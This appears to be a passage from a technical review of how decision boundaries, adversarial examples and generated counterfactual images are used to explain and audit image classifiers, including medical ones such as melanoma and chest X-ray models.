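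Wang and colleagues tested two ways of explaining a decision from the boundary. One uses the gradient at the nearest boundary point, and the other averages gradients along the line from that point to the image. On 1,500 ImageNet photographs, they measured how much of each explanation's weight fell within a box drawn around the object. In the ordinary network, the share was 47% for the gradient at the boundary point, the same as for the plain gradient at the image, and 54% for the average along the line. In the robust network, it was 60% for both the boundary-point gradient and the plain gradient, and 74% for the average.

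Going to the nearest boundary point didn't improve the explanations by itself, while robust training improved all three. Wang and colleagues infer that a single piece of boundary doesn't capture enough, which fits Paiton and colleagues' finding that the boundary is almost equally close in many directions. However, the test rewards explanations that highlight the object. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful explanation would highlight the water and score badly.

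### Real features or defects?

Whether an ordinary network's boundary can reveal its concepts depends partly on what the imperceptible patterns are. Ilyas and colleagues argue that these patterns are real features of the data, as useful to a classifier as ears or a tail. To test this, they altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary network would assign it to another class, then labeled it as that class. A picture of a dog labeled "cat" still looked like a dog to a person. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

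When Ilyas and colleagues chose the new labels at random, the new network classified 63.3% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harder version, they gave every image of one class the same wrong label, so the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still reached 43.7%. It must have learned something from the training set that carried over to normal images, and they conclude that it learned the imperceptible patterns.

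Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that the alterations in the version with random labels also contained faint traces of visible features, which could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy. This objection is weak against the harder version, where visible features would mislead the network. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, makes the broader objection that a network can learn to classify correctly even from unaltered images that all have wrong labels. He treats the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues as a special case of learning from a model's errors, so high accuracy alone doesn't prove that the alterations supplied the information.

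Some adversarial examples seem to be just defects. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed examples that exploit quirks of one classifier rather than properties of the data. These examples don't fool other networks, and training on them doesn't produce a good classifier. Ilyas and colleagues accept this result, and claim only that useful imperceptible features exist, not that they explain every adversarial example.

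Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that the patterns are shortcuts specific to one way of learning. They trained networks on patterns from an ordinary classifier, using several methods, and compared their accuracy with that of networks trained on the original images. On small photographs in 200 classes, training with labels retained 65% of the original accuracy. A method that learns without labels, by matching altered copies of the same picture, retained 7%. When the patterns came from a robust classifier, the two methods retained 88% and 78%.

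This is a good reason to doubt that the patterns capture what a cat is, but it doesn't show what the classifier uses. A network that learned from labels can still base its decisions on a shortcut that only such networks use. The patterns also came from a classifier trained with labels, which may have biased the comparison in favour of that method.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, offer a different explanation. In superposition, a network packs more features into its representation than the representation has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another, and an attacker can exploit this interference. In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis found that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. Adversarial training also reduced superposition in a standard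 image network. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects this reduction with the view of Ilyas and colleagues: adversarial training makes a network drop its fragile features, which leaves fewer to pack in. The dropped features had interfered more than those the network kept.

These views differ on what the nearest boundary point shows about a network's concepts. If the patterns are real features, the point is faithful evidence of something the network uses, but nobody has a name for it. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations of such a network can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model, and that a method that makes the explanations look tidier hides part of what the network uses. If the pattern is a quirk, the point shows little beyond where this network fails. If superposition is responsible, a change to the image might activate the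 network's internal feature for wheels without drawing anything like a wheel, and the network's internal activity would be more informative than the image.

Showing the altered image to other networks can give some idea of which case applies. Ilyas and colleagues found that the original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the network designs that learned best from the relabelled images. A change that fools many separately trained networks is therefore more likely to involve a shared feature than one that fools a single network.

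### Which constraint makes a boundary point readable?

Robust training makes the boundary more readable by changing which features the network uses. In the example with the visible feature and the texture, robust training acts roughly as if both features had extra variance. With an extra variance of 1, the weights become 1/2 for the visible feature and 0.1/1.0025, or about 0.1, for the texture. At the nearest boundary point, the visible feature is then lower by about 0.98 and the texture by only 0.20, so the change is mainly in the visible feature.

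Something similar seems to happen in real networks. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) studies attacks that reconstruct faces from recognition networks, and reports that the gradients of robust networks trace the eyes, nose and mouth. It also cites earlier work arguing that gradients look meaningful when they follow the task-relevant ways in which real images vary. If so, robust training and a search limited to realistic images work for related reasons. But *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares the main directions of variation in natural images with those among the inputs that a network recognises as a class. It finds that they align about as well as chance in ordinary networks and only slightly better in the most robust ones.

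An auditor usually can't retrain the model under examination, and a robust replacement may rely on different features, but the auditor can instead restrict which images the search considers. *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Karimi, Derr and Tang, 2019) does this with a method called DeepDIG. It trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images, to turn an image of one class into a similar image that the classifier assigns to another. A second autoencoder changes the result just enough to restore the original label. DeepDIG then searches the line between the two autoencoders' outputs by bisection until the classifier gives both classes almost the same probability. On CIFAR-10 this worked for 71% to 74% of pairs, whereas starting from random pairs of photographs worked for only 12% to 14% and tended to produce blends of two objects.

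Karimi and colleagues measure how complicated a boundary is by drawing lines between these borderline images and counting how often the label changes along each line. For handwritten digits, the label changed about twice as often in a convolutional network, which scans images for local patterns, as in a simpler one. They also fit a flat boundary to the networks' final representations. This boundary separated ordinary test images with over 99% accuracy, but borderline images with only 37% to 83%. Among the pairs that included 0, the boundary between 0 and 9 was the most complicated and that between 0 and 5 the simplest. Karimi and colleagues suggest this is because 0 and 9 both contain a loop, but they did not test the idea by changing the loop.

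The digits also show that a realistic borderline image may not reveal a concept. DeepDIG's borderline digits look like ordinary examples of the class they started from. When a classifier is undecided between 1 and 2 about a picture that anyone would read as a 1, the picture shows no concept that makes the difference. The autoencoder can produce such an image with an imperceptible change, just as a gradient search can. To reveal a concept, the change must also be one that people can see and name, which is why later methods search among the changes that a generative model can make.

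A boundary point in an existing model is evidence about a nameable concept only if that concept, rather than something hidden in the edit, changes the label. If adding wheels to an image of a ship makes the network classify it as a car, the auditor has a concept to test, but the edit may also have introduced an imperceptible pattern that caused the change. The auditor can check by adding wheels to other ships in a different way, such as by pasting them in from photographs, and seeing whether the label still changes. Robust training makes such a hidden cause less likely, but the findings then apply only to the robust network.

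## How are ambiguous images and minimal changes generated?

A gradient search that can change any pixel usually ends at an imperceptible change, so most later methods search only among the images that a generative model can produce. Such a model turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into an image, and the search changes these numbers instead of the pixels. Early methods of this kind used variational autoencoders (VAEs) and generative adversarial networks (GANs). A VAE is an autoencoder that can also produce new images from random latent vectors, but its images tend to be blurry. A GAN learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones, and its images are sharper but often less varied.

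### Images at a chosen confidence

*Sampling Prediction-Matching Examples in Neural Networks* (Booth, Shah and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to find realistic images that a classifier scores at a chosen confidence, such as 50% for each of two classes. Booth, Shah and colleagues call the set of all inputs with a given confidence a prediction level set. A random image almost never lies exactly on such a set, so they search for images that come close to the target confidence and that a generative model is likely to produce.

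The first test used drawings of a triangle on top of a rectangle, which looked like houses if the rectangle was wide and like rockets if it was narrow. Images generated for a 50/50 target had an average confidence of 51%. Some had proportions between those of a house and a rocket, as we would expect if the classifier uses proportions. Others were extreme, such as those with a very low rectangle. The rectangle's height followed the same distribution in both classes, so these images are probably unfamiliar rather than ambiguous.

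In *BAYES-TREX*, Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2021) turned the idea into a general tool. The search starts from a latent vector, changes it slightly and scores the new vector. The score is the vector's probability under the generative model multiplied by a measure of how close the classifier's output is to the target. If the new score is higher, the search moves to the new vector. If it is lower, the search may still move; for example, it accepts a vector with a third of the old score with a probability of one third. Over many steps, the search visits vectors in proportion to their scores. For digits and clothing, a variant also uses gradients to choose its steps.

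The search for images between classes i and j looks for images where the difference between the two classes' probabilities is 0 and the smaller of them exceeds every other class's probability by 0.5. Closeness to each target is measured with a bell curve that has a standard deviation of 0.05. An image that the classifier splits 55/45 therefore gets about a twelfth of the weight of an equally probable image at 50/50, and one at 60/40 gets about one 22,000th.

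Bayes-TrEx, using a VAE, found borderline images for 38 of the 45 pairs of digits in MNIST and 28 of the 45 pairs of garments in Fashion-MNIST. Ordinary test images cover far fewer pairs. Among 10,000 test digits, the classifier gave two classes a probability between 40% and 60% each for only 12 images, from 10 pairs. The clothing classifier did so for 162 images, from 12 pairs. Booth and colleagues call the generated images ambiguous but note that a person could readily classify some of them.

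They also generated series of images that move from one class to another in steps of 10 percentage points. In the series from 8 to 9, the lower loop shrank towards a single stroke. In the series from T-shirt to trousers, the images had two separate legs even when the classifier gave trousers a probability of only 10%, and most of them combined legs with short sleeves. This suggests that legs alone aren't enough for the classifier to label an image as trousers, and that sleeves or a wide top make that label less likely, though nobody tested this by removing only the sleeves.

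With a GAN, which produces sharper images, the search rarely found borderline digits. Either the search was failing or the classifier rarely gives split answers on sharp images. To find out which, Booth and colleagues trained another classifier to split its answer evenly between two digits for every image, such as half 0 and half 1 for each picture of a 0. The search then succeeded for all ten pairs they tried, so they concluded that the original classifier rarely gives split answers.

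This test doesn't show that the search can find borderline images when they are rare, because about a tenth of all digits meet each of the ten targets for the retrained classifier. Borderline images must exist, since a gradual change from a picture of a 1 to a picture of a 7 has to cross a decision boundary. But if the classifier's confidence changes sharply at the boundary, it is near 50% only in a very thin layer there, which a random search can easily miss.

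The search found no borderline images for CLEVR, a collection of computer-drawn scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. Because the classifier was only about 60% accurate, Booth and colleagues suggest that it is overconfident. That is plausible, but the search may also have missed borderline images, since it worked less well on these scenes. When they searched for scenes that the classifier would confidently label as containing two blue spheres, the average confidence was 89% with a standard deviation of 25 points, compared with 100% and 1 point for images of the digit 4.

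The most informative CLEVR result came from a scene that the classifier was confident about. The researchers searched for scenes without spheres in which the classifier was highly confident that there was a sphere. They found a scene of cubes and cylinders where its confidence was 97.1%. When they removed a small red cylinder, its confidence fell to 0.1%. Removing a whole object was a large enough change to lower the confidence even if it was saturated.

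Researchers can also select confusing images from an existing collection. *MARGIN*, by Anirudh, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2017), links each image to the images that the network represents most similarly. It calculates the share of these neighbours that have a different label, and selects the images whose share differs most from their neighbours' shares. For cats and Great Danes, the selected photographs showed animals with hidden faces or in contorted positions. This suggests that the network relies on faces, which an auditor could test by covering the face in a clear photograph.

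However, the score uses the labels of neighbouring images, not the classifier's confidence, so a selected image need not be near the decision boundary. When Anirudh and colleagues used the same score to find mislabeled emails, it strongly favoured emails far from the boundary. The network may therefore classify some of the most "confusing" photographs confidently and wrongly.

### Removing the model's uncertainty

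A researcher may instead start from one image about which a model is uncertain and ask what causes the uncertainty. *GETTING A CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method for this called CLUE and applied it mainly to Bayesian neural networks, which average the predictions of many plausible settings of the network's weights. If these settings give different predictions for an unfamiliar input, the averaged prediction becomes less certain.

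CLUE searches for a latent vector z that minimises

H(z) + λ·d(z).

Here H is the model's uncertainty about the image generated from z, d is the sum of the absolute differences between that image and the original, and λ sets how much closeness matters. The search begins with the VAE's compressed version of the original. At each step it generates the image, calculates the model's uncertainty and adjusts z along the gradient to lower the total. It stops when the total has nearly stopped falling, or after 35 steps. In one example, CLUE corrected the lower part of a badly formed digit to produce a plausible one, whereas a step along the pixel gradient lowered the uncertainty by adding what looked like noise.

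CLUE moves an input away from the decision boundary, so its output is usually a clear case. The difference between the uncertain original and the confident version explains the uncertainty. In the main experiments, the objective doesn't specify which class the model should become confident in, so a digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 could become a clear 1 if its horizontal stroke disappeared, or a clear 7 if the stroke grew.

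This is one reason to ask for several answers. Another is that a single change may leave out important features, much as one applicant revealed only one of the two causes of approval under the bank's "or" rule. Antorán and colleagues get different answers by starting the search from several random points near the original's latent vector. In *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates*, Ley, Bhatt and Weller (2022) examined all the answers within a fixed distance in latent space and found that many were redundant. Their ∇-CLUE method therefore returns a set of answers that each reduce the uncertainty in a different way. They also introduced GLAM-CLUE, which learns one transformation for a whole group of uncertain inputs, so it doesn't need a new search for each input.

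A change can also make a model confident by exploiting a weakness in the model, without resolving anything that was unclear in the image. Antorán and colleagues tested for this with artificial data from a generative model, which let them calculate the true uncertainty in the data. They scored each method from 0 (best) to 1 (worst) by how much true uncertainty it removed and how little it changed the input. For ambiguous digits, CLUE scored 0.27 and a single step along the gradient scored 0.68. On criminal records with seven features, the gradient step did slightly better, scoring 0.13 against CLUE's 0.18. Antorán and colleagues attribute this to those data being simple, since two features are enough for accurate predictions. This fits the idea that a generative model helps most with images.

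### Flipping the decision

Most work on counterfactual examples goes back to a 2017 article by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell about explaining automated decisions. Their approach looks for a changed input x′ that is close to the original x and receives a chosen answer y′. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) write the usual objective as

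λ·loss(f(x′), y′) + D(x′, x).

The loss measures how far the model's output f(x′) is from the chosen answer, D is a distance, and λ sets their relative weight.

Minimising this objective doesn't generally lead to the decision boundary. Suppose an applicant to the bank has a total of −1, which gives a 27% probability of approval. If the loss is 1 minus the probability of approval, D is the change in the total, and λ is 10, the objective is 7.3 for the original applicant and 6.0 at the boundary. It reaches its minimum of 4.2 where the total is about 2.1 and the probability of approval is 89%. If λ is 4 or less, the objective is lowest when nothing changes. No value of λ puts the minimum at the boundary in this model. To find the nearest boundary point, a researcher has to minimise the distance alone, on the condition that the decision changes.

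To avoid adversarial examples, researchers combined such searches with generative models, at first VAEs and GANs. StylEx (2021) uses StyleGAN2, a GAN whose "style" coordinates control aspects of a picture such as colour or shape. StylEx searches for the coordinates that most affect the classifier's answer, and a person can then look at what each one changes.

Diffusion models later replaced GANs in much of this work because they produce better images and are easier to train. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To edit a photograph, a method adds enough noise to hide some of the details, then removes it in steps, using the classifier's gradient to steer each step towards the chosen class. But classifiers learn from clean images, so their gradients on noisy ones are unreliable.

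DiME, an early method of this kind, generates a clean image at every step and calculates the gradient on that image. According to Oueslati and colleagues, this takes about 1,800 denoising steps for one counterfactual. ACE starts from an adversarial attack and uses a diffusion model to make the changes more meaningful. It then keeps the regions that changed most and restores the rest. DVCE needs only one pass, but it relies on a second, adversarially trained classifier. When the two classifiers' gradients point in very different directions, DVCE moves the target classifier's gradient towards the second classifier's. In *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) object that a second classifier can obscure what the target classifier contributes.

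Luu and colleagues don't use the helper. They first mark the region that matters most for the original label and then let a diffusion model change only that region. One of their results suggests that the classifier would label a cat Persian instead of Egyptian if its fur were longer and fluffier. But their diffusion model also receives a text description of the target class. Given the words "Persian cat", it is likely to draw long fur whether or not the classifier uses fur, so this edit alone is weak evidence about the classifier.

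### Concepts, mirrors and fixed noise

C-VCE, a method by Oueslati and colleagues, starts from named concepts. They train a diffusion model with an internal layer that predicts attributes such as "smiling" or "young". When the user changes one of these attributes, the model redraws the face to match. At each step, a gradient marks the regions that matter most to the prediction, and the method keeps the rest close to the original. When they added smiles to photographs of celebrities, a separate classifier's prediction changed for 97.9% of the images. This shows that the edits work, but it is little evidence of what the classifier uses, because the concept they changed was also the class.

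Such edits would be more useful for testing whether one concept affects a decision about another, but the generative model's training data can limit them. Oueslati and colleagues tried to add beards to women, who almost never have beards in the data. Their method succeeded for only 1.3% of the images, compared with 74.8% for a version of DVCE, whose edits often looked pasted on. They consider the low success rate a strength because it keeps the images realistic, but it is a serious limitation for an auditor, who needs pictures of bearded women to separate the effect of a beard from the effect of sex. When they changed "female" to "male", the method also removed makeup. The output of a classifier that uses only makeup could then change, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that the classifier uses sex.

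*Looking in the Mirror* (Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues, 2025) uses the boundary between two classes in the classifier's final representation, which is flat because the network's last layer is linear. The method treats this boundary as a mirror and moves the image's representation straight towards it and out the other side. A number k gives the position along this path, with 0 at the original, 0.5 at the boundary and 1 at the mirror image, where the two classes have swapped confidences. If the original class starts at 90% and the target at 10%, the target reaches 50% at k = 0.5, about 61% at k = 0.6 and 90% at k = 1. A trained generator produces an image for each value of k.

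In the digit series, the first picture past the boundary had small, meaningful edits, such as a partly erased line. For blood cells and most of the clothing, that picture looked like an adversarial example, and recognisable changes appeared only further on. One exception was a T-shirt that grew sleeves and became a pullover. Nearly all the first pictures past the boundary kept their new label after blurring, so the changes weren't just fragile pixel noise, even where a person couldn't interpret them.

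Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that changes early in the series are critical and later ones are "good to have". This is reasonable for the digits, but for the clothing it would mean that a person can't name the critical change.

*FiRe*, by Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), simplifies the diffusion approach by keeping the noise at a fixed level. It mixes the photograph with noise once (60% photograph, 40% noise), then adjusts the mixture up to 15 times. After each adjustment, a network predicts the clean image in a single step. The classifier's gradient on this image guides the next adjustment, and two other terms discourage small visual defects and changes to the image's content. One mask keeps earlier edits in place, and another limits which changes are visible in the final picture.

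Adding noise flips more decisions but can make the pictures less realistic. When Zeng and colleagues edited smiles with 20% noise, the decision flipped for 87.3% of the faces. With 40% it flipped for 99.9%, and more noise only reduced realism. FiRe runs about three times as fast as MaskDiME, another method from 2026, and needs about an eighth of the computation. On a measure of realism that reduces the influence of unchanged regions, FiRe scored 3.14, compared with 3.97 for one version of ACE and 4.89 for DiME (lower is better).

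### Past the boundary

These methods often return images that are no longer borderline. Luu and colleagues define a counterfactual image as one that the classifier assigns to the target class with high confidence. FiRe stops early only when the target class reaches 85% probability, although a two-class model's label changes at 50%.

The extra distance matters because some of the visible changes may only raise the confidence after the decision has flipped. Zeng and colleagues tested FiRe without early stopping. It flipped the same share of decisions, but it changed an average of 1.42 unrelated facial attributes instead of 1.22, and the pictures were less realistic. Stopping at 85% probably adds some unnecessary changes too.

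To get closer to the decision boundary, an auditor can lower the stopping threshold to just above 50%, or search by bisection between the original and the final image, as DeepDIG does between its two reconstructions. But the change may be hardest to see in the image nearest the boundary, as the blood cell and clothing images from Chowdhury and colleagues suggest. High-confidence counterfactuals are easier to read but exaggerate how much has to change.

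### Does the change come from the classifier or the generator?

In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) make the main objection to these methods. They point out that a generative model is itself a black box, so a visible change may reflect what the generator has learned about images rather than what the classifier uses. The classifier did give the new image a different label, but it is uncertain which part of the change caused this.

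Several results support this objection. Antorán and colleagues found that compressing and rebuilding digits with a VAE that had too little capacity was enough to reduce a model's uncertainty about them. CLUE then highlighted details that the VAE couldn't reproduce, although they had nothing to do with the model's uncertainty. A more powerful VAE reduced this problem. In Bayes-TrEx, the same kind of search found many borderline digits with a VAE but few with a GAN, so the number of borderline images found also depends on the generator.

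Kelly and colleagues found a more extreme case when they used a GAN to turn images that a classifier labeled healthy into ones it labeled diseased. On brain scans, the GAN's images differed more from their originals, pixel by pixel, than almost any two scans in the collection differed from each other. They were also unusually similar to one another, as if the GAN had learned a single transformation that worked on every scan. Part of the cause may be the classifier, which might respond to a simple shortcut that the GAN found, but an auditor can't tell this from the images alone.

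Kelly and colleagues therefore build counterfactuals without a generative model. They first collect images that the classifier labels as diseased, then cover different parts of each image to find a minimal set of pixels that is enough for the diagnosis. In the version that worked best, covering these pixels must also change the diagnosis. To edit a healthy image, they find the most similar diseased image and its selected pixels. They place a small rectangle at the same position on the healthy image and move the values inside it step by step towards those of the selected pixels, running the classifier after each step. If the label doesn't change, they try a larger rectangle. Once the label changes, they smooth the edges.

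The procedure uses no randomness, and an auditor can choose which part of the image to test. On the brain scans, it flipped 85% of the decisions within a perceptual distance of 0.25 from the original. On photographs of skin lesions, it flipped 67% within a distance of 0.48. The GAN and a diffusion model needed larger changes, and on the skin images they flipped more decisions only when Kelly and colleagues allowed larger changes. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because it searches for small changes while the generative models are also meant to produce realistic images. The data sets were also small (3,929 brain scans and 1,250 skin images), which makes it hard to train a good generator.

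The altered patch may look unrealistic, because the method copies pixel values but not their arrangement, so the patch may not have the shape or texture of a tumour. Kelly and colleagues accept this because they want to know what is enough for the classifier to diagnose a disease, not what the disease looks like. An auditor would want to know, for example, if a featureless bright patch were enough for a diagnosis of cancer.

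But the method has no model of realistic images, and it produces patches unlike those the classifier saw in training. The flipped prediction may therefore show how the classifier handles unfamiliar input rather than which concept it uses on real patients. Restricting the patch to values from diseased images makes adversarial noise less likely but doesn't rule it out. The method also needs a varied collection of diseased images because it can only copy values found in them. Kelly and colleagues have not yet tested whether clinicians find the results useful.

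## Do counterfactual images reveal what a classifier really uses?

Medical classifiers are good for testing counterfactual images because specialists can often name what changed. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from benign look-alikes such as moles. They were the smartphone apps Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, the academic models DeepDerm and ModelDerm, and a smaller imitation of the winning entry in a 2020 competition.

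For each classifier, DeGrave and colleagues trained one GAN on close-up images from a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin, and another on ordinary photographs. The GAN receives an image and a target range for the classifier's output, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and redraws the image to match. It must also turn the result back into something close to the original, which discourages unnecessary changes. An earlier version of this method trained the GAN to imitate real images that had the target output, which rewarded it for adding anything typical of those images, whether or not the classifier responded to it. DeGrave and colleagues removed this incentive by comparing the GAN's images with real images of every kind.

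The GAN produced a "benign" and a "malignant" version of each original, on opposite sides of the classifier's decision threshold. Two dermatologists compared the two versions with each other, not with the original, so a flaw that the GAN adds to every image wouldn't look like a difference. They didn't know which version was which, and they saw pairs for different classifiers in random order. At first they described the differences in their own words. After each had described 100 pairs, the team turned the descriptions into a list to choose from, which the dermatologists could still add to. The final set had 192 originals, each with one pair for each of the five classifiers.

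The most frequent difference was darker pigmentation in the lesion, which the dermatologists noted in most pairs. Darker pigmentation usually shifted the prediction toward malignant, as it would for a dermatologist. The exception was ModelDerm on dermatoscope images, a type absent from its training data. Three classifiers also responded to atypical pigment networks, another sign that dermatologists use.

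Other features had little or no medical basis. More prominent grooves in the surrounding skin shifted the predictions of Scanoma and ModelDerm toward benign, and a pinker tint raised or lowered the predicted risk depending on the classifier. In ordinary photographs, the malignant versions consistently had darker surrounding skin. The edits couldn't show whether the classifiers respond to skin tone or to lighting, because either can make skin look darker in a picture.

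DeGrave and colleagues checked the effect of tint without the GAN by using a formula to shift the colours of all 20,260 dermatoscope images. As the counterfactuals had suggested, pinker images got more benign predictions from DeepDerm and more malignant ones from Scanoma. This is the strongest result in the audit, because the GAN can't have caused it. They couldn't reliably add or remove most other features separately, such as a pigment network, so those findings are less certain. The number of pairs in which the dermatologists noted a feature is also only a rough guide to its importance, since they can miss a subtle change that has a large effect on a classifier.

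### Eyes, X-rays and eyeliner

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues applied Google's StylEx to classifiers for eight tasks. The classifiers predicted cataracts, poor blood sugar control and low haemoglobin from photographs of the front of the eye; sex, smoking and high blood pressure from images of the retina; and race and the presence of any abnormality from chest X-rays. The researchers changed one style coordinate at a time by a fixed amount. They ranked the coordinates by the share of images in which the classifier's probability changed by more than 0.15, and a panel of clinicians, social scientists and engineers interpreted the top ones.

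This ranking still favours images near the decision boundary, even though no edit had to flip a decision. Near the boundary, the same change in logit moves the probability most, as in the loan model.

Some edits showed signs that doctors already know, such as spokes in the lens for cataracts, wider retinal veins for smoking and an enlarged left ventricle for abnormal X-rays. Others pointed to quirks of the data. Thicker eyeliner raised the predicted probability of low haemoglobin, probably because women wear more makeup and more often have low haemoglobin. Higher collarbones made the race classifier less likely to predict that a patient was Black. Collarbones appear higher in X-rays taken at the bedside. In a summary under the same title, Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024) report that the racial mix differed between bedside and standing X-rays, in the direction that would explain this effect.

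Lang and colleagues stress that their method doesn't establish causality. This warning mainly concerns medical conclusions, since eyeliner doesn't cause low haemoglobin. The edits do provide some evidence on a separate causal question, whether eyeliner changes the classifier's output. But the objection from Kelly and colleagues still applies, because the generator may have changed something else along with the eyeliner.

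The familiar signs are encouraging, but nobody knew in advance what the classifiers used, and a panel can find a plausible explanation for almost any result. Based on hospital admission rates, this panel would have expected higher collarbones to make a prediction of "Black" more likely. When the opposite happened, the panel explained it by the make-up of the training data. That explanation may well be right, but a stricter test needs a classifier whose cues are known beforehand.

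### Planted shortcuts

One way to know what a classifier uses is to plant a shortcut in its training data. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) did this for effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*. They made the disease correlate with the direction from which the X-ray was taken, at ten strengths, and trained a classifier at each. A generative model then redrew the X-rays as if taken from the other direction. The redrawing changed 11% of the diagnoses when there was no planted correlation and 47% when the correlation was strongest.

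Ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem. On real images, all ten classifiers had an AUC between 0.72 and 0.84. The AUC, a common measure of performance, is the chance that a classifier scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one.

The 11% matters for an auditor, who usually has only one classifier and can't compare it with a clean one. The generator may have caused some of these changes. In a separate evaluation of the generator, a reference classifier's output matched the original effusion label for only 73% of X-rays after a change of direction. The reference classifier makes mistakes, but the edit may also sometimes add or remove signs of effusion.

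Xing and colleagues count changed diagnoses, so their test involves the decision boundary directly. But this count depends both on how strongly the classifier relies on the shortcut and on how many images are close enough to the boundary to cross it. A very confident classifier could therefore rely heavily on the shortcut and still change few diagnoses.

Before testing a method that looks for shortcuts, it is also important to check which ones the model has learned, because the method shouldn't lose credit for missing one that the model ignores. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes a test on sound classifiers with five planted correlations, of which the models learned four. The method, which looks for concepts that recur across explanations, clearly identified three of these. For the fourth, where the planted sound was wind,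 it found a "continuous sound". It raised no false alarms for models without a shortcut.

Attempts to repair classifiers also provide indirect evidence. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared several repair methods on image classifiers with strong planted correlations and little data. The most consistently effective method added counterfactual images to the training set. When Xing and colleagues added X-rays redrawn from the other direction to the training data, the share of changed diagnoses stayed near 12% even under the strongest correlation. These repairs would probably have done little if the edits had not changed the shortcut the classifier was using.

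### Controls for real concepts

A method that finds a planted artefact may still miss the features doctors care about. Rahman, Islam and colleagues therefore trained control classifiers to detect real features of skin lesions and tested whether an audit could identify what each had learned (*Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, 2026).

Their audit uses a diffusion model with seven adjustable inputs (knobs), one for each feature on a checklist for diagnosing melanoma. The features include pigmentation, a blue-whitish veil, vascular structures (visible blood vessels) and regression structures (areas where the lesion has partly faded). A separate concept model estimated the seven values for each training image. To test a classifier, the researchers move one knob from 0 to 1 in steps while keeping the other six, the starting noise and the overall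 colour target fixed. They call the resulting series of images a sweep. The knob's effect is the average change in the classifier's logit from the first image to the last.

A second concept model, trained separately on the same expert-labelled images, measured what each knob changed. For four of the seven concepts, the concept's own knob raised it more than any other knob did. The knobs for the other three (veil, streaks, and dots and globules) failed this test.

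The first two control classifiers, one for pigmentation and one for veil, learned to separate images in the top quarter for their concept from those in the bottom quarter. Before running the audit, Rahman and colleagues set a rule that the matching knob must have the largest positive and significant effect for at least three of four sets of starting values. The pigmentation control passed for all four sets and the veil control failed for all four, so the audit wasn't valid by their rule.

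The control was largely at fault. Only 41 of 33,126 images had an estimated veil value of 0.5 or more, so the top and bottom quarters differed in veil by only 0.33 standard deviations. They differed much more in vascular structures (1.22) and pigment network (1.12 in the opposite direction), and the classifier probably learned these differences. The vascular and pigmentation knobs each raised its logit by 4.9, compared with 1.2 for the veil knob. The audit may therefore have described the classifier better than its label did, though the poor veil knob makes it hard to be sure.

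Rahman and colleagues then built better controls. They paired each image that scored high on a concept with a low-scoring image that had the same diagnosis and similar scores on the other six concepts. The two images in a pair differed by at least 2.14 standard deviations in the target concept and by at most 0.16 in any other. They trained four networks for each of the four concepts with working knobs, and the audit identified the target concept of all 16.

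The same concept model had labeled these controls and supplied the values for training the generator, so a shared error could have produced the agreement. When Rahman and colleagues built new controls with labels from the second concept model, the audit identified all 12 targets across three concepts. For the fourth concept, regression, they found only 37 training pairs, too few under their rule. The four networks for each concept share the same images, so the results are better counted as success on four concepts, three of them confirmed with other labels, than as 28 independent successes.

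### Intervention and association

Rahman and colleagues compared their audit with TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), a widely used method from 2018. TCAV trains a linear classifier to separate the network's internal activity on images that show a concept from its activity on random images. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. For each test image, TCAV calculates whether moving the activity slightly along this vector would raise the logit for a class, such as melanoma. The TCAV score is the share of images for which it would. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) explains that a random direction gives an expected score of 0.5, and that the score for a real concept can change with the choice of random images.

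TCAV tests how the network responds to a direction, but it finds that direction from correlations in example images. If images with a veil usually also show blood vessels, the direction may partly represent blood vessels. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that the linear classifiers used to find these directions are often accurate while relying heavily on features that only correlate with the concept.

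TCAV identified the target of 11 of the 16 matched controls. It failed on all four vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, and on one pigmentation control. Part of the problem is that in the last layers Rahman and colleagues tested in their convolutional networks, the gradient of the logit is the same for every image, so each run scores exactly 0 or 1. Other layers or versions of TCAV might do better. TCAV also passed the faulty veil control, because its concept images had been selected using the same misleading labels.

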